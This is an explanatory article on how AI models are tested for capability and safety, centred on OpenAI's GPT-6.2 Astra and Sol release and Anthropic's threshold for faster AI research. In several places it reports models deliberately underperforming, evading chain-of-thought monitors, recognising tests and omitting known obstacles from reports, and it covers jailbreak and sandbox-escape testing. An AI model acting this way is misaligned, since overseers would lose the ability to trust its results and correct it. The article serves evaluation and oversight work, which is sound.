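# How AI models are routinely tested for capability and safety, and who does the testing

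## What routine evaluation consists of and who does it

AI evaluation means testing what AI models can do and how often they do things they should not. Most of it concerns large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. Many now also work as agents, running code, browsing the web and operating other software over many steps without a person approving each one. A model's developer, the company that trains it and decides on its release, tests it during training, before release and afterwards, and publishes many of the results in a document called a system card. Government institutes, non-profit organisations and commercial contractors test some of the same models. Developers use the results to decide who may use a model, when, and with what safeguards.

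### Three recurring jobs

Evaluators have to settle what to measure, measure it, and then check whether the measurements match what the model does once people use it.

Developers decide what to measure largely from their safety frameworks, which are written policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as having published frameworks by April 2025. A developer begins work on a framework with threat modelling. It works with specialists in fields such as biology or computer security to identify how a model could contribute to severe harm and which missing skill currently prevents that harm. If the specialists believe that novices who want to make a biological weapon mostly fail at the laboratory work, the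 developer tests whether the model can guide them through laboratory procedures.

The framework then sets capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places Astra, a model released that September, above the company's Critical threshold for hacking. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover flaws that nobody knew about in many kinds of well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with no step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards even for its own employees' use of the model.

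The second job is to measure a model's abilities and failure rates. A failure rate is the share of cases in a stated set where the model does something it should not.

The third job is to compare the results with real use, since the two can differ. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. Treating such a rate as the chance of a bad answer in ordinary use would be too pessimistic. Too much optimism is probably more dangerous, since a model can pass every test and then misbehave in a situation that nobody tested. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research called it "very difficult" to make sure that evaluators can use results to learn much about settings they didn't test.

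Evaluators also build tests from problems that arise in use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures and turning users' complaints into new test cases. Once a model passes these reliably, engineers keep running them as regression tests to catch old faults that come back. Tests collected this way will still miss faults that no user has run into.

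### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives "capture the flag" tasks as an example. The testers hide a "flag" in a target computer system and give the model the tools to work as an agent. A program can mark the result, because the model either finds the flag or doesn't.

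A behaviour evaluation tests what a model tends to do. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and counted flags for serious misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct at odds with what the people in charge intended. Astra drew roughly half as many flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison covers only one set of tasks, so it does not show how often Astra misbehaves elsewhere.

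Much of the literature calls this second type a propensity evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says these evaluations measure how likely a model is to respond in certain ways, but sets them aside to focus on capability tests. The two types are prone to different errors. A capability score can be too low because the testers gave the model poor instructions or tools, so they put effort into elicitation, the work of bringing out the model's full ability. The score can also be too low because the model holds back. When OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform on purpose and evade its monitors, the model could do so undetected.

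The result of a behaviour test depends on which situations the testers chose and whether the model recognised them as tests. This recognition, known as evaluation awareness, may change how the model acts. The International Network points out that a model may recognise a test without ever mentioning it. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a similar caution to the system card, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

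### From training checkpoints to monitoring

Before training starts, staff decide which training runs to assess closely. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who skip the heavier assessments for models trained with less than a set amount of computing power, except for specialised models such as those that learn mainly from biological sequence data. During training, developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, and can run quick automated benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) on them. A sudden jump in the scores calls for a closer look, as does an oddly low score, which may mean that the test is broken or that the model is deliberately underperforming. Early checkpoints are hard to assess because benchmarks may be uninformative before fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model responds.

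Testing gets slower and more expensive near the end of training. The cheapest assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer considered safe enough to release, which automated benchmarks can do within days. If the new model is clearly stronger, testers check the specific skills a harmful plan would require, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Occasionally they simulate a large part of the plan. They might give novices a set of laboratory tasks, let some use the model and others only ordinary online resources, and compare how many in each group succeed. The difference is the model's uplift. These trials cost so much that the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically and applying the findings to similar models.

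Then the developer's employees start to use the model. For Astra, OpenAI introduced behaviour tests that could block any internal use. After those came a period of restricted access, before the model was released more widely to staff as a coding agent. Software monitored the model's tool use and could page someone with the power to stop the job.

Most of a system card covers tests done before public release. OpenAI gave Astra difficult requests to see whether it answered safely, harmless ones to see whether it refused too much, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers design to get round a model's training to refuse. OpenAI ran many of these tests without the extra filters that protect the finished product, so that the results would reflect the model's own behaviour.

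Outside evaluators, meaning organisations other than the developer, often come in at this point and get little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice before release is common. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed on five business days with Astra, reduced the scope of its work, and in the end received only four days. According to AEF-1, a disclosure standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. UK AISI's early estimates were that automated tests can be done in a few days, while a thorough assessment with expert attackers or human trials can take several weeks. A short window therefore rules out the kinds of test that give the strongest evidence.

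After release, much of the work shifts to monitoring. OpenAI runs a misalignment monitor on all of Astra's tool use by outside customers. Models are also retested when something changes. The triggers UK AISI lists are a major update, a new tool such as web search, or an outside advance that lets users get more out of an existing model. New rounds of testing can follow quickly. OpenAI added GPT-6 Luna, a sibling of Astra, to the Astra system card on 22 September 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page already lists a further addendum for a Luna update of 29 October.

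### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models, and most use a separate team from the one that builds them. They also hire contractors to build tests. Gray Swan, which makes automated tools for attacking models, worked with OpenAI on Astra's resistance to prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone plants malicious instructions in material an agent will read.

Non-profit evaluators include METR, which studies what models can do on their own, as well as SecureBio, Redwood Research, Transluce and Palisade Research. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Some evaluators may now work inside developers with access to internal systems. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that these evaluators keep full editorial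 control and have no other significant business with the developer.

UK AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models and publish methods. Governments can draw on national security expertise that other testers lack. Britain and the United States belong to the International Network along with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Government testing does not amount to certification. In an early account, UK AISI described the science as too young for an evaluator to declare a system safe. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published by NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

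Independent benchmark makers publish sets of tasks that anyone can run, which lets outsiders compare models from rival companies. Terminal-Bench, for example, tests agents on technical tasks such as building the core of the Linux operating system from source code.

The developer decides whether to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum describes designated decision-makers who can stop a launch and who formally accept any remaining risk, and some companies separate them from the people who run the tests. According to NPR, no law requires a developer to use outside evaluators, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it.

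### How a benchmark score comes about

Evaluators give the model each task through a harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and limits. The model usually attempts each task several times because its output varies. A grader then decides whether each attempt succeeded, and the evaluators average the results. Errors in how the harness is set up can make a score inaccurate. OpenAI revised Astra's published results on HealthBench, a set of health questions, after finding that it had misconfigured the original run.

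The grader may be a program, a person or another language model with a marking scheme. Programs suit coding tasks because they can run the code. Models often grade free-text answers, and the International Network wants evaluators to check those grades against human judgements on a sample. Anthropic notes that an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Graders also mark good work wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did.

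Evaluators also have to choose how to combine the results of repeated attempts. If a model succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The first figure suits a tool whose user can pick the best of several answers, and the second suits a customer-service agent that has to get it right every time.

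A score is also an estimate, because the tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks that the makers might have written. If a model solves a proportion p of n independent tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a model that solves 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the score is 80% give or take 3.5 points. If a second model scores 82% on a benchmark of the same size and the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 2.5 points. The interval for the two-point lead then runs from roughly −3 to +7. Because that range includes zero, the lead may be noise.

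*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out two corrections to this calculation. The first applies when both models answer the same questions. The models tend to do badly on the same ones, so much of the luck in the choice of questions affects both equally and cancels out if the evaluator subtracts the scores question by question. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, the error on the difference in the example falls from 2.5 points to about 1.8. This correction requires no extra testing, but the remaining error is still too large to establish a two-point lead.

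The other correction usually makes the standard error larger. Some benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. These questions carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times what the simple formula gave.

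All of this assumes that the evaluator cares about the wider class of tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on that wider class from accuracy on the fixed benchmark, where chance enters only through variation in a model's answers. The difference between two models can be statistically significant on the benchmark while the evidence is too weak to show a difference on similar tasks. Error bars also don't correct for contamination (test answers in the training data), weak construct validity (a test not measuring the quality it is meant to measure), or saturation (the best models all scoring too high for the benchmark to separate them).

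Asking a model each question several times averages out the variation in its answers, but doesn't reduce the error that comes from which questions happen to be in the set. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a three-point difference four times out of five, even if answers do not vary between runs. HumanEval, a well-known programming benchmark, has 164 problems.

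## One release from test to decision: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the launch announcement, recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. GPT-6 Astra had come out only eleven weeks earlier, and many of the gains OpenAI advertised were moderate. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional work, the new Astra beat the September model by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run.

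In the safety assessment, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, roughly the ability to help develop further AI models, and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not. No model OpenAI had previously released to the public had met that threshold. In biology and cybersecurity, some outside evaluators got different results from OpenAI's.

### What the system card contains

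OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) begins with a change log, a safety overview, and sections on training data and on how OpenAI's employees use the models. The next section is the Preparedness Assessment, in which OpenAI gives each model a level in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The card then describes the safeguards. In September's card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put this assessment in the tenth section, after about 70 pages on topics such as jailbreaks, health advice, false statements and deception.

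In each field, the card separates the evaluations relevant to a threshold from "additional informational assessments". Biology has one set of evaluations for the High threshold and another for Critical, the level above it. Cybersecurity has only a Critical set and self-improvement only a High set, probably because of the levels earlier models had reached. GPT-6 Astra had already reached Critical in cybersecurity, so OpenAI had little reason to test for High again, and no released model had yet reached High in self-improvement.

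OpenAI repeated many of its behaviour evaluations, which lets it compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in his newsletter, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. The card includes a test called Blocker Deception, which, judging by its name, measures this tendency. The September card had Coding Deception in the same place. OpenAI had made the switch by 7 October, when it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for updates to two sibling models.

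That October card also leaves out two tests from September. One measured how safely a model handles risky requests when it can take actions, and the other measured whether it takes planted bait while working on hard hacking problems. The card adds a test called MentalHealthBench. OpenAI may have chosen some of these tests to suit the particular models, so the changes aren't necessarily permanent.

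OpenAI also retires tests that have become too easy. In September it dropped two prompt-injection tests, Connectors and Search and Function-Calling, because recent models had saturated them. Other tests are nearly saturated too. The success rate against malicious instructions hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, which cut failures by a factor of 18. On a test of whether users can override higher-priority instructions, the model reached 99.99%. A later model can hardly improve on that score, so the test is now useful mainly for catching a decline.

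OpenAI warns against comparing a new score with one from an old card, because its policies, graders and test sets keep changing. The safest comparison is between models in the same card, where OpenAI publishes older models' results alongside the new ones to make the comparison fair. It sometimes tests later versions of the older models than the ones it first launched.

### How scores become levels

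OpenAI first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches High capability if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and Critical if it could create new ones. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a threat without human help.

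Under the 2025 version, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. GPT-6 Astra met the first, which concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws on its own. The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

In the same version, a model reaches High for self-improvement when it helps OpenAI as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can act as an agent that is better than human research scientists, or when progress stays about five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

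No benchmark measures these things directly. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI sets cutoff scores for its automated tests in advance, and a model that passes them may have reached the threshold. OpenAI can then gather stronger evidence from expert testing or human trials. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, considers the evidence and makes a recommendation, so test scores alone do not determine the level.

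Judgement matters most when the results are ambiguous. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. That conclusion requires less evidence than showing that a model has the ability. OpenAI used similarly cautious wording for the GPT-5.6 models, which it was "treating" as High in cybersecurity and biology. A level can therefore be a precaution, assigned even if OpenAI has not seen a model do everything in the definition.

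None of the GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol both reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached High in self-improvement.

### Five tests of AI self-improvement

OpenAI divides its self-improvement tests into an initial stage and a secondary stage, according to the card, as quoted by Mowshowitz. The initial stage has two tests. In one, Internal Research Debugging, OpenAI gives the model the code and logs from a failed OpenAI research experiment and asks what caused the failure. If the material has stayed private, the model is less likely to have seen the answers in training than it would be with a public benchmark. But OpenAI can only grade an answer if it knows the cause, so the test presumably leaves out failures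 its researchers never explained.

In the other initial-stage test, KernelGen 1P, the model has to write a kernel, a small program that performs a calculation on a chip. The kernel must run faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip and produce the same output. Faster kernels make research cheaper because training a model repeats the same kinds of calculation an enormous number of times. Requiring the same output stops a model from gaining speed by skipping part of the calculation.

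In the secondary stage the model has to train other models:

- In NanoGPT, it tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of prediction accuracy.
- In PostTrainBench Lite, it takes a language model that has already been through training and tries to make it better at a particular task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power.
- In MLE-Bench Revised, it uses data from a machine-learning competition to train and refine a model. OpenAI scores that model's predictions on examples it kept back, then ranks the performance against reference solutions.

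These secondary tests cover more of the research process than finding the cause of a failed experiment, which only requires a model to reason about evidence that someone else collected. To do well at NanoGPT, a model has to think of a change, run the training, look at the result and decide what to try next. But all five tests have a clear target that OpenAI chose, and none checks whether a model can pick a research question worth asking or notice that an unexpected result is important. That matters less for the High threshold, which concerns the kind of help an engineer could give, than it would for Critical.

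Mowshowitz calls the NanoGPT score a "huge jump". He doesn't think the tests are enough for a great picture, but he considers them good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the models. OpenAI has published some of this experience. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

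An agent that finishes fewer than half of such tasks alone can still save time, even if a researcher has to complete its work, and it can make several attempts at once. OpenAI's researchers evidently value the agents. In a survey about what they would trade to keep them for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These are stated preferences, and people may overstate how much a favourite tool helps them. The figures also cover agents in use up to October, so they don't show how much GPT-6.2 Astra alone added.

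Some other results show little difference between Astra and Sol. On FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the company Cognition, Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Mowshowitz notes that the two are also very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, although several other tests show substantial differences. Any threshold splits a continuous range of ability in two, so fairly similar models can end up with different levels. Because Sol is cheaper, someone with a fixed budget could also run about five attempts with it for each one with Astra, which might make up for some of the gap in ability.

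The difference in levels probably had a limited effect on the launch, because both models were already at Critical in cybersecurity and OpenAI gave both what it describes as its strongest safeguards yet.

OpenAI is concerned about more than faster research. A model could alter evaluation code or results, generate unsuitable training data, plant weaknesses in research software or mislead researchers about experiments. Such work might look ordinary and cause no immediate harm, but compromise the safety measures for a later model. A research agent might also get hold of passwords or a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If models help build and check their successors, a flaw in one could make the next round of tests less reliable.

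### Where the outside results differed

Two outside organisations tested the new Astra in biology and two in cybersecurity. Mowshowitz summarises their results and interprets OpenAI's own as follows.

| Field | Tester | Result for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | OpenAI | Slightly lower on tests for the High threshold, with a small net gain on tests for Critical |
| Biology | Sequitur Research | Large improvements |
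| Biology | SecureBio | Some improvements and some declines |
| Biology | Two leading experts | Weak overall at thinking up threats |
| Cybersecurity | OpenAI | A moderate gain, though hard to interpret |
| Cybersecurity | UK AISI | At the frontier |
| Cybersecurity | Irregular | No improvement on GPT-6 Astra |

The evaluators may have reached different results in biology because they used different tasks or tested the model under different conditions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows how much conditions can vary. SecureBio had access to several checkpoints of that earlier model, and presented results for the version described to it as the representative launch candidate and for a "railfree" copy with no outside filters and no trained tendency to refuse. It also separated results by harness. Without the Codex harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the Virology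 Capabilities Test. If one evaluator of GPT-6.2 Astra used a railfree copy and another used the ordinary model, refusals alone could make their scores differ.

Mowshowitz instead suspects that Astra recognised the tests and was less inclined to do well on them, consciously or not. He sees possible signs of the same behaviour in its answers to SecureBio and in some of UK AISI's work. His explanation is plausible, because OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. However, it does not easily account for Sequitur's results. If Astra held back on biology tests, it should have held back on Sequitur's too, unless those tests were harder to recognise or something about them made the model more willing to try. The best way to find out would be to run the same tasks on the same version of the model under each evaluator's conditions.

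Even with Sequitur's findings, OpenAI kept both models at High in biology. Mowshowitz also doubts that they should be rated Critical, though not with much confidence. To prepare for a model that does reach Critical, OpenAI is developing four representative scenarios to guide its threat modelling and safeguards.

The cybersecurity findings are easier to reconcile. UK AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra among the strongest models, while Irregular compared it with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The older model was already very strong at hacking, so its successor could be at the frontier without having improved.

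Saturation may explain part of Irregular's flat result, but probably not all of it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older model solved 20 of 22 challenges in a suite called Atomic at least once, which left little room for progress. On CyScenarioBench, though, the average success rate had risen from 27% to only 59%. On FrontierCyber, where models attack real software and hardware without planted flaws, most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. If Irregular used the same tests again, a clearly stronger model could have scored higher on at least two of them.

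Two weeks after the release, UK AISI published another result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took the institute five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke through it without human help, and the newer model took just over five hours. UK AISI called the pace of progress since April "striking". But because both models completed the test, success on it does not show that the newer one is better.

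The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because it believes the models are capable of more than they showed, but an attack on a company with people watching its network could still fail.

None of this could have raised the cybersecurity level, because both models were already at Critical, the framework's highest level. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may need a level above Critical. Without one, a model could become much better at hacking and keep the same rating.

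### A drop in jailbreak resistance

OpenAI found in testing that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen, so it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. A refusal boundary is the line between requests a model will answer and those it will refuse.

In the September card, OpenAI explained how it tests for jailbreaks. One test uses a fixed set of attacks on biology, violence and cybersecurity safeguards, written by other models told to break earlier versions of GPT. Half of the attacks come from a model whose output OpenAI kept out of the training data, to check that the tested model hasn't just learned to spot familiar attacks. In another test, the attacker reads the model's answers and changes its approach over several turns. The attacker gets a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

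This score requires a model to withstand every attempt, so it magnifies small differences in how often the model withstands a single one. A model that withstood 99% of independent attempts would have about a 37% chance of withstanding 100 in a row. At 98%, the chance would be about 13%. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker can learn from each failure, but the example shows why a developer might act on a small decline.

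OpenAI had already trained GPT-6 Astra to apply a stricter boundary to users the company flagged as potentially high-risk, refusing a wider range of their requests, including requests with both harmless and dangerous uses. A stricter boundary doesn't necessarily fix the weakness that a jailbreak exploits, and it may deny useful answers to legitimate biologists and security researchers. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's plain account of the decline and noted that the company had only partly mitigated it.

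OpenAI also tightened access to versions that refuse less. It had planned to let a group of testers use GPT-6 Astra for advanced cybersecurity work first, then extend that access for defensive use through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it planned to limit the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests at launch to a smaller group with separate approval for a programme called Daybreak Red.

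Mowshowitz is less satisfied with how OpenAI handles falling scores in general. He thinks the company should be more curious about them and have some idea of why they happened. The cause can greatly affect what a developer should do. A lower biology score suggests that a model is less dangerous without its safeguards only if the drop comes from less knowledge, rather than from more refusals, holding back or a badly set-up test.

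OpenAI's September card does address one decline. GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful requests that combined text and images, and OpenAI noted that the difference was not statistically significant. That is a reasonable explanation for a small drop on one test. If a drop were too large to be noise, or if scores fell on several tests, a developer would have to look at the model's answers to find the cause.

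### The decision to release

The day after the launch, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes how it makes such decisions. The document divides a model's development into research, use by employees and release to the public, with a safety review before each new stage. Reviewers consider whether all the protections together are enough for the model's abilities and the access it will have. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on monitoring and on keeping models in isolated systems without live internet access, because it cannot yet count on the models' alignment. To test these systems, it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of them.

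Monitoring remains important after release, but in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Mowshowitz expects this kind of monitoring to soon be of little use in the cases where it matters most, if it is still useful there now. He accepts that, for now, monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

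According to OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but OpenAI does not commit to sending every decision to either body. Under the April 2025 framework, the chief executive or someone he chooses makes the final release decision, and the board can reverse it.

The process can stop a release, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. That model may have been as capable of AI research as its successor, since OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra only as its first externally deployed model at the High level for self-improvement.

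## Turning a threshold into a measurement: Anthropic's test for faster AI research

OpenAI defines its High level for self-improvement by the kind of help a model gives its researchers. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), includes a related threshold based on whether AI has doubled the pace at which AI improves. The company has warned that AI could speed up model development until it outpaces the work on safety measures, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. Since 2024, Anthropic has changed both the threshold's wording and the evidence it uses to decide whether a model has crossed it.

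### How the wording changed

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023 and logs later versions on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Under the early policy, its staff tested how well a model worked on its own, using tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025, version 2.1 split the existing threshold for AI research and development (R&D) in two. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", roughly the combined gain from more computing power and better methods.

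If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to describe the most pressing risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. The policy was a stronger promise then than it is now. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the new version, 3.0, dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes on balance that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the risk from all its released models together. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's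 board, can request outside reviews of these reports and must approve the reviewers.

Version 3.0 described the AI research threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. In April, Anthropic specified the second meaning in version 3.1. That threshold is harder to reach, because researchers who get twice as much done still have to share the same computers.

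Days later, in the system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the test as a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace of progress. One sudden jump would not be enough, nor would a doubling that came from buying more chips. A model can also cross the threshold by fully automating Anthropic's AI research, which is probably much harder.

### When the test tasks ran out

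Anthropic used to rely on automated research tasks that could rule out a model's ability to do a researcher's job. A model that failed at work a researcher finishes in a few hours clearly could not do the whole job. Success was harder to interpret, since the job also involves choosing problems and working on them for months.

By November 2025, these tests were close to useless for this purpose. Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly saturated all of them, said the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, quoted in *wunan's shortform*. He saw very little evidence in the system card to rule out a dramatic acceleration soon, although he suspected the model was still limited in how long it could work on its own. Mythos Preview later completed two of three research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model's results. Three tasks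 are too few to estimate a success rate with any precision.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It acknowledged that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. For its February Risk Report, it also surveyed staff about how they used the model.

METR reviewed the report's section on automated research and found the survey to be weak evidence. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer choices and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's other objection, which would apply even to a much better survey, was that Anthropic argued mainly about whether a model could fully automate research, although progress could speed up a great deal before that happened.

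METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only had the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any major field of research. Anthropic agreed to make corrections, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drops the complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence but keeps the objection about acceleration before full automation.

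METR published the review on 8 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but it did not cover that model. Outside checks on Risk Reports can be useful, but they can also come too late to cover the most important model.

### What staff and their code can show

Anthropic measures how much its models help its own staff in several ways, and the simplest is to ask the people who use them. Heavy users of Opus 4.5 gave a median estimate of twice their normal output, and in a March 2026 staff survey the median was four times. In October, employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated about 12 times their normal output on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

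The October figure came from informal polls on Slack. METR considered them very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because one person's gain is different from the whole company's, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that result, which makes it less relevant to Anthropic's staff. Still, a rise from 4 to 12 is better evidence of how useful people find the models than of how fast the company is moving.

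Anthropic also counts how much code its contributors merge, or add to the company's shared codebase. Compared with 2021–2024, the amount merged per person per day was 2.5 times as high in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as high in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as high in the second. This count doesn't depend on anyone's memory or enthusiasm, but it includes long-winded code and code that nobody needed.

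In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development at each level of automation. The share at AL4, the level at which Claude "leads" the work under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models did the rating. If they tend to overstate Claude's role, the index will be too high. A constant bias would affect the trend less, but a change in how the models rate the work could distort the trend too.

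The index doesn't measure speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, staff could get through 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from this help. The gain could also be smaller, because people have to supervise the work that Claude leads.

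### From eight times the code to twice the progress

An engineer might spend half the week writing code and the other half planning experiments, reviewing code and interpreting results. If AI made the coding eight times faster and left the rest unchanged, a week's work would take 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 0.56 weeks, so the engineer would get about 1.8 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, the other work would limit the gain to a factor of two.

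Anthropic's count is of code merged, though, and engineers can change how they divide their time. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates what eight times the code implies about a researcher's total output. He gives this as his own view, with which some of his colleagues disagree. He starts with a standard formula from economics:

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Here Y is the researcher's total output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. If code rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, total output rises by a factor of M^β. If β is one half and M is 8, that factor is √8, or about 2.8.

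The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa also tried versions in which code and other work replace each other more or less easily, and over a wide range the answer stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers will spend less time on it as they get faster at writing it. To produce eight times as much code, they would then have had to write it about 23 times faster, which would have freed a lot of time for everything else.

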